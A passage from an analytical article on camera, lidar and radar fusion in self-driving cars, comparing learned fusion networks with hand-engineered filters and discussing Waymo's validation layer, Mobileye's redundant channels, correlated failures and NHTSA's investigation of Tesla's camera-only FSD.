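The weights depend only on the difference between the scores. Scores of −3 and −5 also give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the formula cannot reduce both sensors' weights when both are poor. If the camera drops out of the calculation, the lidar's weight becomes 1, whatever its score.

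### Learned gates and routers

A learned gate multiplies features by a number that usually lies between 0 and 1, whereas a Kalman filter's validation gate can only accept or reject a measurement. A small network computes a score z, and the sigmoid function g = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) converts it to the gate's value. The values of several gates need not add up to 1, so a network can turn down the camera and the lidar together.

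A gate's position in the network determines what it controls. Liang and colleagues put theirs after the convolution that mixes camera and lidar features. The network averages each feature channel over the whole grid, passes the averages through a trained linear layer and a sigmoid, and multiplies every channel by the result. Because the features are already mixed, these gates do not weight the sensors separately. A gate on the camera features alone, before the convolution, comes closer to a weight for the camera.

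A mixture of experts does something similar with whole branches of a network. One branch might process only camera data, another only lidar data, and a third both. A router scores the branches, softmax turns the scores into weights pₖ, and the output is Σₖ pₖ Eₖ(x), where Eₖ(x) is the output of branch k for the input x. Some routers run only the branch with the highest score, which saves computation, but the output can jump when a different branch gets the highest score. With two branches, softmax is the same as a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so scores of 2 and 0 again give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. *RAF* (Park, Jeong and Yoon, 2026) cites a mixture of experts built to handle sensor failures.

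### Too many combinations for a table of rules

Written rules can also vary their weights by weather, distance and class, but they have to cover many cases. Paek and colleagues sort the K-Radar data into seven kinds of weather, five classes of object and four bands of distance. Measuring the error of three sensor types separately in each combination would take 3 × 7 × 5 × 4 = 420 measurements for one quantity, such as range. Distinguishing day from night would double that.

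Engineers who set the weights by hand could fill in a table with fewer combinations of conditions by assuming, for example, that fog and distance affect a sensor independently, but they would have to check that assumption. A network uses the same coefficients for every combination and fits them jointly, so it can pick up interactions that nobody thought to measure. If the training data lacks a combination, however, the network has to extrapolate, and engineers can't spot the gap as they could spot a blank entry in a table.

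The other main argument is that weak evidence from several sensors can add up, as in the example with two inputs of 0.6. *DPFT* (Fent, Palffy and Caesar, 2024) provides some support for this with a network that combines camera and radar data from K-Radar. The network starts with 400 query points in the space ahead of the car, projects each into the image and two views of the radar data, and uses cross-attention to collect features near the projected positions. It then merges these features by keeping the largest value of each. The mAP was 8.9% with the camera alone, 36.2% with the radar alone and 50.5% with both, which is more than the sum of the two single-sensor scores.

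A likely explanation for that result is that a camera can recognise a car but often misjudges its distance, so few of its boxes overlap the real car enough to count. Once the radar supplies the distance, the camera's evidence becomes useful. The camera was also limited by a small network, a single view and a lot of bad weather. Fent and colleagues see the gain from combining the sensors as an advantage over object-level fusion. However, their comparison of sensors does not include an object-level merger of the same camera and radar detectors, so it does not show how much of the gain a hand-written rule could have achieved.

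Hand-set thresholds can also discard evidence inside a single sensor. Radar software usually keeps only the echoes that stand out from their surroundings. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026) tests the same detector on this reduced data and on nearly unreduced data. With ordinary training on labelled boxes, the reduced data gave an mAP of 49.0% and the fuller data between 45.8% and 48.9%, depending on how the researchers arranged it. The fuller data scored higher only after preliminary training in which the network learned to fill in hidden parts of the radar signal. It then reached 55.9%, compared with 50.8% for the best reduced version with its own preliminary training.

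The deleted echoes contained useful information, but training on detection errors alone did not extract it. Using the fuller data also made detection about 11 times slower.

### Waymo's argument from experience

The driverless-taxi company Waymo argues for learning on grounds of maintenance and scale in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026). Early self-driving systems used separate modules to detect pedestrians, track cars and notice when a light turned green. Waymo found that such systems become unmaintainable as they grow. It now prefers fewer, larger models, an approach that "lets the data, rather than brittle human priors, determine what is relevant". It expects these models to improve with more data and computing power, as large language models have. It also uses large "teacher" models to train smaller ones that can run in the car.

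This is a developer's account of its own product, and it doesn't include measurements comparing the old design with the new one. It covers the merging of specialised models in general, and sensor weights are only part of that. Waymo's safety record can't settle the question either, because it reflects the performance of the whole vehicle, including a separate layer that checks the planned path. Waymo also still uses prior knowledge. The same article describes detailed maps as a powerful "prior" that helps the car when visibility is poor.

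### Attention between sensors in bad weather

*Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* (Paek and Kong, 2025) presents ASF, a method that combines camera, lidar and radar using cross-attention. A separate network for each sensor first produces features on a common grid. ASF divides the grid into patches and converts each sensor's features for a patch into a list of numbers, which has the same length for every sensor. Cross-attention uses these lists as its keys and values. In the best-scoring configuration, each patch measures 0.8 by 0.8 metres, so the area ahead of the car, 72 metres long and 32 metres wide, contains 3,600 patches.

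The query is a set of trained numbers, the same for every patch, so any difference in weight between two patches comes from the sensor features. Paek and Kong explain that the query trains mainly on features that are usually available in the training data, and so learns to match the sensors that supply them. To prepare the network for missing sensors, they sum the detection loss over all seven sensor combinations (each sensor alone, each pair, and all three). They keep the three sensor networks fixed while training the fusion part.

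The table compares ASF with the better of two earlier networks, 3D-LRF and L4DR, in each condition. Both earlier networks fuse lidar and radar. The scores are AP, in percent, for ordinary cars in K-Radar. The loose measure requires an IoU of 0.3 seen from above, and the strict one requires an IoU of 0.5 in three dimensions.

| Weather | Better earlier network, loose | ASF, loose | Better earlier network, strict | ASF, strict |
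|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.0 | 88.2 | 53.0 | 71.8 |
| Overcast | 89.6 | 90.2 | 64.1 | 87.0 |
| Fog | 95.4 | 98.9 | 73.2 | 79.4 |
| Rain | 81.1 | 89.0 | 53.8 | 73.0 |
| Sleet | 62.3 | 80.4 | 46.2 | 67.5 |
| Light snow | 89.1 | 89.2 | 60.2 | 78.0 |
| Heavy snow | 74.9 | 78.4 | 37.0 | 66.4 |

On the loose measure, most of ASF's advantage is in sleet and rain. On the strict measure, its advantage is large in almost every condition, including normal weather. Much of the improvement therefore comes from placing boxes more precisely and has little to do with the weather. The camera contributed almost nothing, since ASF's overall strict score was 73.6% with it and 72.9% without it.

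Tests of the same trained network with fewer sensors show more clearly what fusion adds. Over a wider area and at a 3D IoU of 0.3, its AP for cars in heavy snow was 54.5% with lidar, 56.5% with radar and 65.4% with both. In sleet, the figures were 64.9%, 45.9% and 74.4%. In both conditions, the two sensors together scored about 9 points higher than the better one alone. Damaging the camera lowered the overall score by less than 2 points, while removing the lidar's forward returns lowered it by about 20.

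3D-LRF and L4DR also learn their weights, so these results show that one learned fuser outperformed two others but do not compare it with hand-engineered fusion. They also do not isolate the effect of the attention weights, because Paek and Kong varied the patch size, the number of parallel attention calculations and several other settings, but did not replace the attention with fixed weights. Training on all seven sensor combinations accounted for just under 2 points for cars and almost nothing for buses and trucks.

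ASF, like every network that uses K-Radar's standard data split, was trained on all the weather conditions in the test set. Fent and colleagues point out that the test frames also come from the same drives as the training frames and contain similar scenes. *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* reports that when whole drives were kept out of training, bird's-eye-view AP for cars fell by 5 to 10 points in radar networks without pre-training. For pedestrians, AP fell from 39.1% to 0.5% in a network using the reduced radar data. The held-out drives may also be harder, so the overlap may not explain the whole drop. ASF's scores therefore measure its performance in weather and on roads like those in its training data.

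### A gate for partly blocked cameras

Snow or water on a lens may cover only part of an image, so a single weight for the whole camera would discard good pixels along with bad ones. In July 2026 Park and colleagues presented Reliability-Aware Fusion (RAF), which calculates a gate for every position in the camera's feature map. A small network estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 from the camera features, and RAF multiplies the features by 0.2 + 0.8R, which scales them from a fifth of their strength when R is 0 to full strength when R is 1.

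K-Radar has no labels for blocked pixels, so Park and colleagues created a substitute. They sorted the dataset's 58 drives into 21 with a clear image, 9 with a fully blocked image and 28 in between. During training, the software projects each occupied cell of the lidar and radar data into the image and compares its features with those of the pixels there. To allow for small alignment errors, it searches a five-by-five-pixel window for the best match. The comparison learns to give high similarity in clear images and low similarity in blocked ones. In a partly blocked image, it then gives high values where the view is clear and low values elsewhere. These values become the training targets for R. Only the small network runs in the car.

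The gated features still pass through concatenation and a convolution. In the version based on 3D-LRF, the camera supplies 256 of the 1,792 concatenated feature channels, so R only partly determines the camera's weight.

Park and colleagues added a camera to finished versions of L4DR and 3D-LRF, with and without the gate. The figures are AP for cars seen from above, in percent, at an IoU of 0.5:

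| Network | Clear image | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| L4DR, camera without gate | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| L4DR, camera with RAF | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8 | 73.0 | 38.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera without gate | 70.4 | 65.5 | 30.8 |
| 3D-LRF, camera with RAF | 72.2 | 74.5 | 38.4 |

Without gating, the camera helped when the image was clear and hurt when it was fully blocked. When the image was partly blocked, the camera made little difference to L4DR but lowered 3D-LRF's score by 7.5 points. With RAF, partly blocked images became useful, and fully blocked ones did almost no harm. Across all conditions, L4DR's score rose from 77.5% without a camera to 82.0% with RAF, and 3D-LRF's rose from 64.5% to 71.0%.

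The gain for L4DR is more convincing than the gain for 3D-LRF. Paek and Kong list 3D-LRF at 73.6% on the same measure, but in Park and colleagues' run it scored 9 points lower without RAF and was still below 73.6% with it. Small differences may also be due to chance. When Fent and colleagues trained their own K-Radar network three times, its scores had a standard deviation of 1.1 points, while RAF's gain for 3D-LRF in partly blocked images was 1.5 points. RAF was also trained and tested on K-Radar's standard split, which puts the same drives, with the same kinds of blockage, in both the training and test sets.

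Park and colleagues also trained RAF's gate on detection errors alone, without the labels for clear and blocked images. L4DR then scored 76.4%, lower than the 78.6% it reached with a camera and no gate. 3D-LRF's bird's-eye-view score hardly changed, but its 3D score fell from 39.1% to 33.1%. The gate improved detection only when its training included labels for which drives had usable images. ASF's attention weights did learn from detection errors alone, although its loss covered every combination of sensors.

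## Two other positions: an independent check, and cameras alone

Some developers use learned fusion but add a check that should still work when the fused result is wrong. Tesla's driving software uses only cameras, so it does not have to weigh one type of sensor against another. Both approaches still require a way to tell when a sensor has become unreliable.

### Waymo's fusion network and its checker

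Waymo describes its design in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*. A network called the sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and supports fast reactions. A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes from camera images. For example, if a vehicle ahead is on fire but the lane is clear, this model can prompt the car to turn around. A world decoder uses the output of both networks to predict what other road users will do and generate a path for the car.

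The encoder outputs a list of objects, which people can read, and embeddings, which are learned lists of numbers that only other networks can use. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, explained the use of learned representations in an interview for Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He thinks nobody can write down a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

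Engineers can test the encoder separately by comparing its object list with what they know was in a recorded scene. They still can't tell from the list how much the camera contributed to each detection. And because the decoder also uses the embeddings, a complete list does not guarantee a safe path.

Waymo therefore adds a separate validation layer in the car, which checks every path the decoder proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. In its August 2026 article, Waymo calls this layer independent and a "hard backstop", but also "AI-based". The layer uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards and penalties. The limits may be written rules, but some of the software that applies them is learned, so engineers have to test the layer too. Waymo gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a path or how often those rejections are correct.

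In the Axios article *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said that "pure end-to-end systems" could not meet the company's safety bar at its scale. These systems turn sensor data directly into steering commands. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends also favour Waymo, which has a long head start in testing.

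### What a checker can catch

If the checker receives the same list of fused objects as the planner, it can reject a path that runs through a pedestrian listed 30 metres ahead. But if fusion missed the pedestrian, the list shows an empty road and the checker approves the path. The checker also misses errors in position. If the list places the pedestrian a metre too far from the path, a path that appears to leave 1.5 metres of room leaves only half a metre.

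In an invented example, a car meets a million pedestrians in its path. Fusion misses 100 of them, and the planner makes a dangerous mistake with another 100. A checker that catches 99% of the planning mistakes reduces the total from 200 failures to 101. Even if it caught every planning mistake, the 100 failures from fusion would remain. If the checker also had its own lidar detector that found 90% of the pedestrians fusion missed, the total would fall to 11.

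A checker can catch some perception errors without its own sensors if it makes more cautious assumptions about the same objects. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software had the woman's position but repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. A checker that used those predictions would have made the same mistake, but one that assumed any object beside the lane might enter it at walking speed could have slowed the car earlier. It would also have slowed the car for signposts and people waiting on the pavement unless engineers added exceptions. Those exceptions could fail in combination, as Uber's rules did.

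A checker could also use the lidar points directly and brake whenever enough of them lie in the car's path, regardless of the fusion network's output. This would catch many pedestrians the network misses, but spurious points from rain could trigger braking, and frost on the lidar would disable the checker.

Waymo's world decoder produces "signals for trajectory validation", so the validation layer depends at least partly on the networks whose output it checks. Waymo does not say whether the layer also receives sensor data directly. Waymo calls the layer "independent", but that may be truer of its software than of its perception.

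### Two channels with separate sensors

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems, splits perception into two channels, one for cameras and one for radar and lidar. According to its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), each channel has to detect everything that matters for driving and build its own model of the surroundings. Mobileye tested the channels in two fleets, one driving on cameras alone and the other on radar and lidar alone. In the finished car, the camera channel is the "backbone" and the other is a backup.

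The argument for this arrangement is that sensors in a fused system complement one another but may not be able to replace one another. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the same point. Overlapping fields of view provide some redundancy, but a system designed to need all three sensors has no independent channel to fall back on.

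Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, adds on the company's *True Redundancy* page that a car with two channels can keep driving when one fails, whereas a car with low-level fusion has to stop at once. He overstates the difference. Paek and Kong trained their fusion network on every combination of sensors, and it still detected cars with only lidar or only radar, although the network itself remained a single point of failure.

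One drawback of separate channels is that both may drop a faint object that feature-level fusion could have detected. Another is that some tasks can't be duplicated. For example, the car depends on its cameras to tell a red traffic light from a green one, because neither lidar nor radar can.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when the channels disagree. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 10,000 real objects and reports a ghost on 1 in 10,000 empty stretches of road, and all these errors are independent. The result depends on the rule for braking:

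| Rule | Missed objects | False braking |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two channels, brake if either reports an object | 1 in 100 million | about 1 in 5,000 |
| Two channels, brake only if both do | about 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Three channels, brake if any two do | about 1 in 33 million | about 1 in 33 million |

With two channels, reducing missed dangers increases false braking, and vice versa. Mobileye passes each channel's model of the surroundings separately through its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety framework, a set of written rules for matters such as safe distances and right of way. This suggests that a danger in either model can make the car respond, which would favour avoiding misses over avoiding false braking.

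### When both channels miss the same object

Mobileye also argues on its *True Redundancy* page that two channels need far less testing than a fused system, tens of thousands of hours of data compared with hundreds of millions. For example, if each channel fails once in 10,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour once in 100 million hours. Confirming the single-channel rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, while confirming the combined rate directly would take about 300 million.

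All of this depends on the two channels' misses being independent. If they were, two channels that each miss 1 object in 10,000 would both miss only 1 in 100 million. But if 1% of each channel's misses had a cause that made both fail, those shared misses alone would amount to 1 object in a million, which is 100 times the rate under independence.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic give a general formula in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...* (2021). If each channel has a small failure probability p and the failures have a correlation ρ, then

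P(both fail) ≈ ρp + p²

For rare failures, ρ is nearly the same as the share of each channel's failures that have a common cause. With p at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 9 million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 |

The p² term matters only once the correlation is about as small as p, so a given correlation matters more as the channels improve. If engineers improve both channels tenfold, to 1 miss in 100,000, an independent pair would improve a hundredfold. With a correlation of 0.01, the pair improves only about tenfold, and both channels then miss together 1,000 times as often as they would if they were independent.

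This can happen even if the channels share no components. Suppose 1% of objects are hard to detect, and each channel misses 1 in 100 of those and none of the others. Each channel then misses 1 object in 10,000 overall. Even if the channels miss hard objects independently of each other, both miss 1 object in a million. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night could be one of these hard objects, because the camera image has little contrast and dark fabric may return fewer laser pulses. Fog weakens both camera and lidar, which leaves radar as the only unaffected sensor in Mobileye's second channel.

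Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small neural networks to recognise handwritten letters or objects in small photographs, and measured how often both networks made the same mistakes. When the two networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was about 0.71 for letters and 0.74 for photographs. Training them on separate data lowered the correlation to about 0.58 and 0.65. Giving them different structures or different starting weights made almost no difference.

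The researchers also sorted the test images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was between 0.23 and 0.45 for the most uncertain eighth of images and nearly 1 for the most confident eighth, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other usually was too. Mislabelled test images could explain part of this. If the same pattern held in a car, high confidence scores from both channels would offer little protection against a shared mistake.

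Training the networks to make different errors could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it also made them less accurate. Using different views of three-dimensional digits to stand in for different sensors worked better, but not well enough to achieve the full saving in test data.

These figures are not estimates for a car. Gottschalk and colleagues caution that their findings do not apply directly to sensors as physically different as camera, lidar and radar. Their networks also got 9% to 34% of the images wrong, while the failures that matter in a car are far rarer. Still, the experiments show that building two networks separately is not enough to make their errors independent.

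Proving independence also takes a lot of data. Under their most favourable assumptions, Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that a direct test of whether perception is safer than a human driver needs 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent subsystems reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 raises it to 37 billion. Showing that the correlation is low enough for the full reduction takes about as much data as the direct test. In the example of the two channels, 30,000 hours of driving would contain about three failures per channel, far too few to show whether 1 in 100 is shared.

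Mobileye's saving therefore depends on an assumption that its short tests can't confirm. Engineers can support the assumption by other means, such as giving the channels separate power supplies, computers and training data, and deliberately testing them in fog and darkness. A second channel is still valuable if the assumption is only roughly true. Even with a correlation of 0.1, it reduces misses by a factor of ten.

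Mobileye itself no longer treats a low average failure rate as sufficient. *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) adds a requirement to eliminate "unreasonable risk", so a company could not excuse a foreseeable failure of both channels just because it was rare.

### Musk's argument against more sensors

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, argued in August 2025 that lidar and radar make cars less safe because "sensor contention" creates ambiguity. Landymore's *Leaked DMs Show Elon Musk Blatantly Lying About Self-Driving Safety* quotes the posts, in which Musk asked, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?"

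Musk starts from the correct premise that sensors disagree. A radar may report a ghost object where the camera image shows an empty road, and software has to resolve the conflict within a fraction of a second.

The next premise, that the system must choose one sensor, is wrong for a measurement such as distance, because a Kalman filter combines both estimates. Amir Husain, an AI entrepreneur whose reply Landymore quotes, objects that combining sensors produces a better estimate than any of them can produce alone. That is true if the stated errors are about right. In the earlier example, the camera has a typical error of 5 metres and the radar has a stated error of 1 metre. The fused distance estimate becomes worse than the camera's own once the radar's real error exceeds about 5.2 metres.

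Husain's objection is less complete when the question is whether an object exists at all, because the car can't brake for half an object. Even then, nobody has to choose a permanent winner. Suppose the odds of a stopped car ahead are 1 to 100. The radar reports one, and the camera does not. The radar detects 90% of stopped cars and wrongly reports one on 1% of empty roads. The camera also has a false alarm rate of 1%, but it misses 5% of stopped cars in clear daylight and 90% in strong glare. If the errors are otherwise independent, the probability of a stopped car is:

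| Evidence | Clear daylight | Strong glare |
|---|---|---|
| Camera reports nothing, no radar fitted | 0.05% | 0.9% |
| Camera reports nothing, radar reports a car | 4% | 45% |

The radar report is probably false in daylight, but in glare it is almost as likely to be true as false, so the car should slow down. The answer to Musk's question depends on how likely each sensor is to be wrong at that moment. Software that used the daylight figures in glare would still get the answer wrong.

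Engineers also know that something is wrong when two sensors disagree by more than their stated errors predict, as with the knocked radar described earlier. A camera-only car can compare overlapping images or successive frames, but glare, fog and darkness may affect all of them in the same way.

Musk's argument also requires that resolving sensor conflicts badly does more harm than the extra sensor does good. Some evidence supports this. Adding radar gave the Munich race car more false tracks, and adding a partly blocked camera made one of Park and colleagues' networks worse when it had no gate. With their gate, the camera improved the score slightly, so the harm came from the weighting. But Paek and Kong's network did better in sleet with lidar and radar together than with either alone. These results all measure detection or tracking, not crashes.

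One of Musk's two supporting claims was that Waymo's cars "can't drive on highways". Landymore points out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel and no paying passengers. Even if Waymo had avoided highways, that would not have shown that sensor disagreement was the reason.

The other was that Tesla had turned off its radars "to increase safety". This may have been true of those radars, since older units measured angles coarsely and produced ghost echoes. But in private messages from May 2021, when Tesla was removing radar, Musk wrote that cameras combined with a very high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, and that no such radar existed. Landymore sees a contradiction and accuses Musk of lying. The two statements are compatible if Musk objected only to poor radar. In that case, though, a good enough radar would be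 worth adding despite contention, so contention is not a general reason to use cameras alone.

A camera-only design also costs less and has fewer parts to align. Mobileye uses its camera channel alone in SuperVision, a hands-free driver-assistance system, and adds radar and lidar for cars without a driver. Waymo's Thirumalai told Axios that the company's models had far better visibility with all three sensor types than with one or more removed, but gave no figures.

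### The US investigation of Tesla's camera system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that a person has to supervise. In October 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), the evaluation covers about 2.4 million vehicles and examines whether FSD could detect such conditions and respond appropriately.

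When Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when poor visibility has impaired the cameras and warn the driver early enough to act. By March 2026, this system had become the focus of the case. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as the system's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

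The agency had by then identified nine crashes. In those it reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's replies revealed additional crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The pedestrian died on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its crash report on 27 June 2024 and started developing an update to the detection system the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Tesla had said publicly in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", its new way of processing camera data, eliminated the problem of glare.

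On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will examine six further incidents. *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* (Chakraborty, 2026) describes this as a step the agency must take before it can seek a recall. The upgrade does not mean that NHTSA has found a defect.

The nine crashes can't show whether camera-only cars crash more often than cars with several sensor types. NHTSA selected them because visibility was poor, and its summaries give neither the distance FSD drove in such conditions nor a comparable figure for other cars. The count may also be too low, because Tesla reported that limits in its data kept it from consistently identifying all relevant crashes. The summaries also don't establish that radar or lidar would have prevented any of the nine.

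On 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla how much time passes between fog, dust or glare first appearing, the software recognising it, the driver being alerted and FSD switching off (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It also asked which conditions the software cannot recognise, how far away it can detect objects in each, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust the training data contained. NHTSA excluded ordinary rain and darkness on the grounds that wipers and headlights can deal with them.

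In one question, NHTSA asks for emails, tests and safety assessments related to a Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA does not describe the document's contents, so the title alone proves little. Another question concerns a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla had until 12 August to reply. No outcome was public by early December 2026.

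### Judging a camera from its own images

The investigation supports the limited point that removing radar and lidar removes conflicts between sensor types, but the software still has to judge how much to rely on the cameras. When an image is washed out and shows no car, the road may be empty or there may be a stopped vehicle hidden by the glare. A car with radar can give the radar more weight when it detects glare, but a camera-only car has to slow down, stop or hand control to the driver.

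At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a driver who needs 3 seconds to take over from the system travels 90 metres before braking. Stopping at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64 metres, so to avoid a stationary vehicle by braking, the driver needs an alert at least 154 metres before reaching it. In strong glare the camera may not detect the vehicle at that distance, so the glare itself has to trigger the alert.

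The detector that recognises glare can make mistakes too. If engineers set it to respond to slight glare, drivers will receive many needless alerts and may start to ignore them, but if it responds only to severe glare, some alerts will come too late. NHTSA's July request covers both the detector's false alarms and its misses, along with any loss of detection that resulted when Tesla reduced needless braking in poor visibility.

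## Which approach is more accurate, and does the advantage survive a change of conditions?

A fair test would score a hand-engineered fusion method and a learned one on the same sensor data, then repeat the comparison in conditions that neither was set up for. Researchers rarely do this. They usually compare a new network with older ones, or a network that uses two sensor types with one that uses a single type. Osterburg and colleagues came closest in June 2025, when they gave a network called HiLO and two Kalman filters the same lists of objects from a camera and four radars.

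### Two filters and a small transformer

Osterburg and colleagues recorded their data in western Germany with an Opel Insignia. Its sensors were similar to those of production cars, with one forward-facing camera and a short-range radar at each corner. Each sensor's built-in software tracked objects and output their position, size, velocity, class and stated error. The car also carried six lidars, used only to produce labels for training and scoring.

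The dataset has 1,849,356 samples, taken every 40 milliseconds during about 20 hours of driving over 19 days. Of these, 922,081 came from highways and 927,275 from cities. The researchers used 75% of each group for training, 15% for choosing settings and 10% for the final test. They split the data by recording date so that nearly identical moments could not appear in both training and test.

The standard filter, called AKF, assumes that every object keeps a constant velocity. It finds candidate pairs of objects whose boxes overlap once enlarged by their reported errors, then chooses among them by Mahalanobis distance, with a chi-squared limit as its validation gate. The improved filter, AKFA, adds an extra error term for each sensor type, because the errors reported by the sensors' own trackers tend to be too small. A search algorithm chose the extra error terms, process noise, gate and confidence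 thresholds that scored best on the validation data. Both filters therefore use formulas written by engineers with parameters fitted to data, which makes them a stronger baseline than filters tuned by guesswork.

HiLO is a transformer, a network built from attention layers. It processes all the object lists at once and compares every detection with every other, so it can link detections of the same object. Twenty trained queries then collect information by cross-attention, and each outputs either a box with a class or "no object". The network has 186,187 parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and runs in 3.4 milliseconds on a laptop processor.

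HiLO and the filters all start from finished object lists, so the comparison tests only how well they combine those lists. A network that fused features would also have had access to more sensor data than the filters.

### Results on highways and in cities

The table shows F1, in percent. A reported box counts as correct if its IoU with a labelled box is at least 0.5.

| Tested on | Trained or tuned on | AKF | AKFA | HiLO | HiLO's lead over AKFA |
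|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Highway | 43.2 | 46.7 | 69.1 | 22.4 |
| Highway | Both | 42.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 13.9 |
| Highway | City | 41.8 | 45.9 | 47.7 | 1.8 |
| City | City | 28.3 | 29.4 | 44.3 | 14.9 |
| City | Both | 28.6 | 29.2 | 41.9 | 12.7 |
| City | Highway | 28.5 | 29.3 | 37.0 | 7.7 |

HiLO was much more accurate than AKFA on familiar roads. On highways, it found 68.0% of the labelled objects, compared with 45.7% for AKFA, and 70.3% of its reports were correct, compared with 47.8% for AKFA. Its matched boxes also fitted the labels more closely, with a mean IoU of 70.0% against 65.0%.

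Since all three methods had the same lists, the filters must have been using them badly. Osterburg and colleagues suspect that the filters' models leave out important effects, but do not identify them. One such effect could be a constant offset in a sensor's positions. A box of the right size around a car 1.8 metres wide fails the IoU test if it is more than 0.6 metres to one side, and the failure counts as both a false report and a missed car. Increasing the sensor's stated error would reduce its weight without removing the offset. A network can learn the offset from labelled boxes, including how it changes with the other car's position.

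An engineer could also measure such an offset and subtract it, but neither filter includes that correction. A better set of written rules might therefore recover some of the 22.4 points.

The filters performed almost as well on a different type of road from the one they were tuned on. AKFA lost 0.8 points on highways when tuned in the city, and 0.1 in the city when tuned on highways. HiLO lost 21.4 points on highways and 7.3 in the city after the same changes. Its lead over AKFA shrank from 22.4 points to 1.8 on highways and from 14.9 to 7.7 in the city.

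HiLO had evidently learned a lot about highway traffic as well as the sensors. Vehicles on a highway are mostly ahead or behind, spread over long distances, while in a city they are closer and more often to the side. A network trained in the city would have seen few distant vehicles, which may be why its score dropped much more on highways than the highway-trained network's score did in the city. The remaining lead of 1.8 points could be due to chance, because the highway test set covers only about an hour of driving and Osterburg and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between training runs.

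The filters' stability is an advantage, but the test suited them because the car and its sensors stayed the same, and a filter's error figures mainly describe the sensors. Frost or fog would change the sensors' errors and make those figures wrong, as in the earlier example of the knocked radar. The filters also scored lower than HiLO in every row of the table, so a developer who cared only about F1 would have had no reason to choose AKFA, even for unfamiliar roads.

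Training on both kinds of road recovered much of the loss, though HiLO still scored 8.7 points lower on highways than when trained on highways alone. Osterburg and colleagues think the network is too small to learn both domains fully, but they did not test a larger one. To keep the training set the same size, they used only every second sample from each domain. Neighbouring samples are 40 milliseconds apart and nearly identical, so this probably had little effect. Mixed training also helps only if developers know in advance which roads to record.

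### Limits of the HiLO test

An automatic tool produced the labels from the lidar data. One advantage is that the labels do not come from the camera or radars under test. But the same tool labelled both the training and the test data, so HiLO could learn patterns specific to the tool, such as the length it assigns to a half-hidden truck. The filters were less able to do this because they had only a few adjustable parameters.

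The tool also missed objects, so Osterburg and colleagues removed some camera and radar detections that had no label nearby. This is reasonable if the lidar had missed a real car, but it may also have removed false detections, which a fusion system needs to reject.

Another limit is that the filters carried no tracks from one sample to the next. For each sample, a filter started with one sensor's list, merged the others in order of arrival, output the result and deleted every object. HiLO also keeps nothing between samples, so the reset puts them on equal terms. In a car, though, a Kalman filter would keep its tracks, so it could retain a vehicle through a few missed detections and require several matches before reporting a doubtful one. The reset did not remove all history, because the lists came from trackers inside the sensors. A tracker added after HiLO would help it too, so it is unknown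 which approach would gain more.

All the absolute scores are low. Even after tuning in the city, AKFA correctly reported 29 of every 100 labelled objects there and added about 68 boxes that matched no labelled object. HiLO correctly reported about 43 and added about 51. Many of the failures may be boxes in slightly the wrong place, since the IoU rule is strict, but F1 does not distinguish these from cars the system missed completely. F1 also gives a parked car 80 metres away the same weight as a pedestrian directly ahead.

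The transfer test covers only a change of traffic and roads. Osterburg and colleagues did not break down the results by weather or switch off a sensor.

### A filter that did worse than lidar alone

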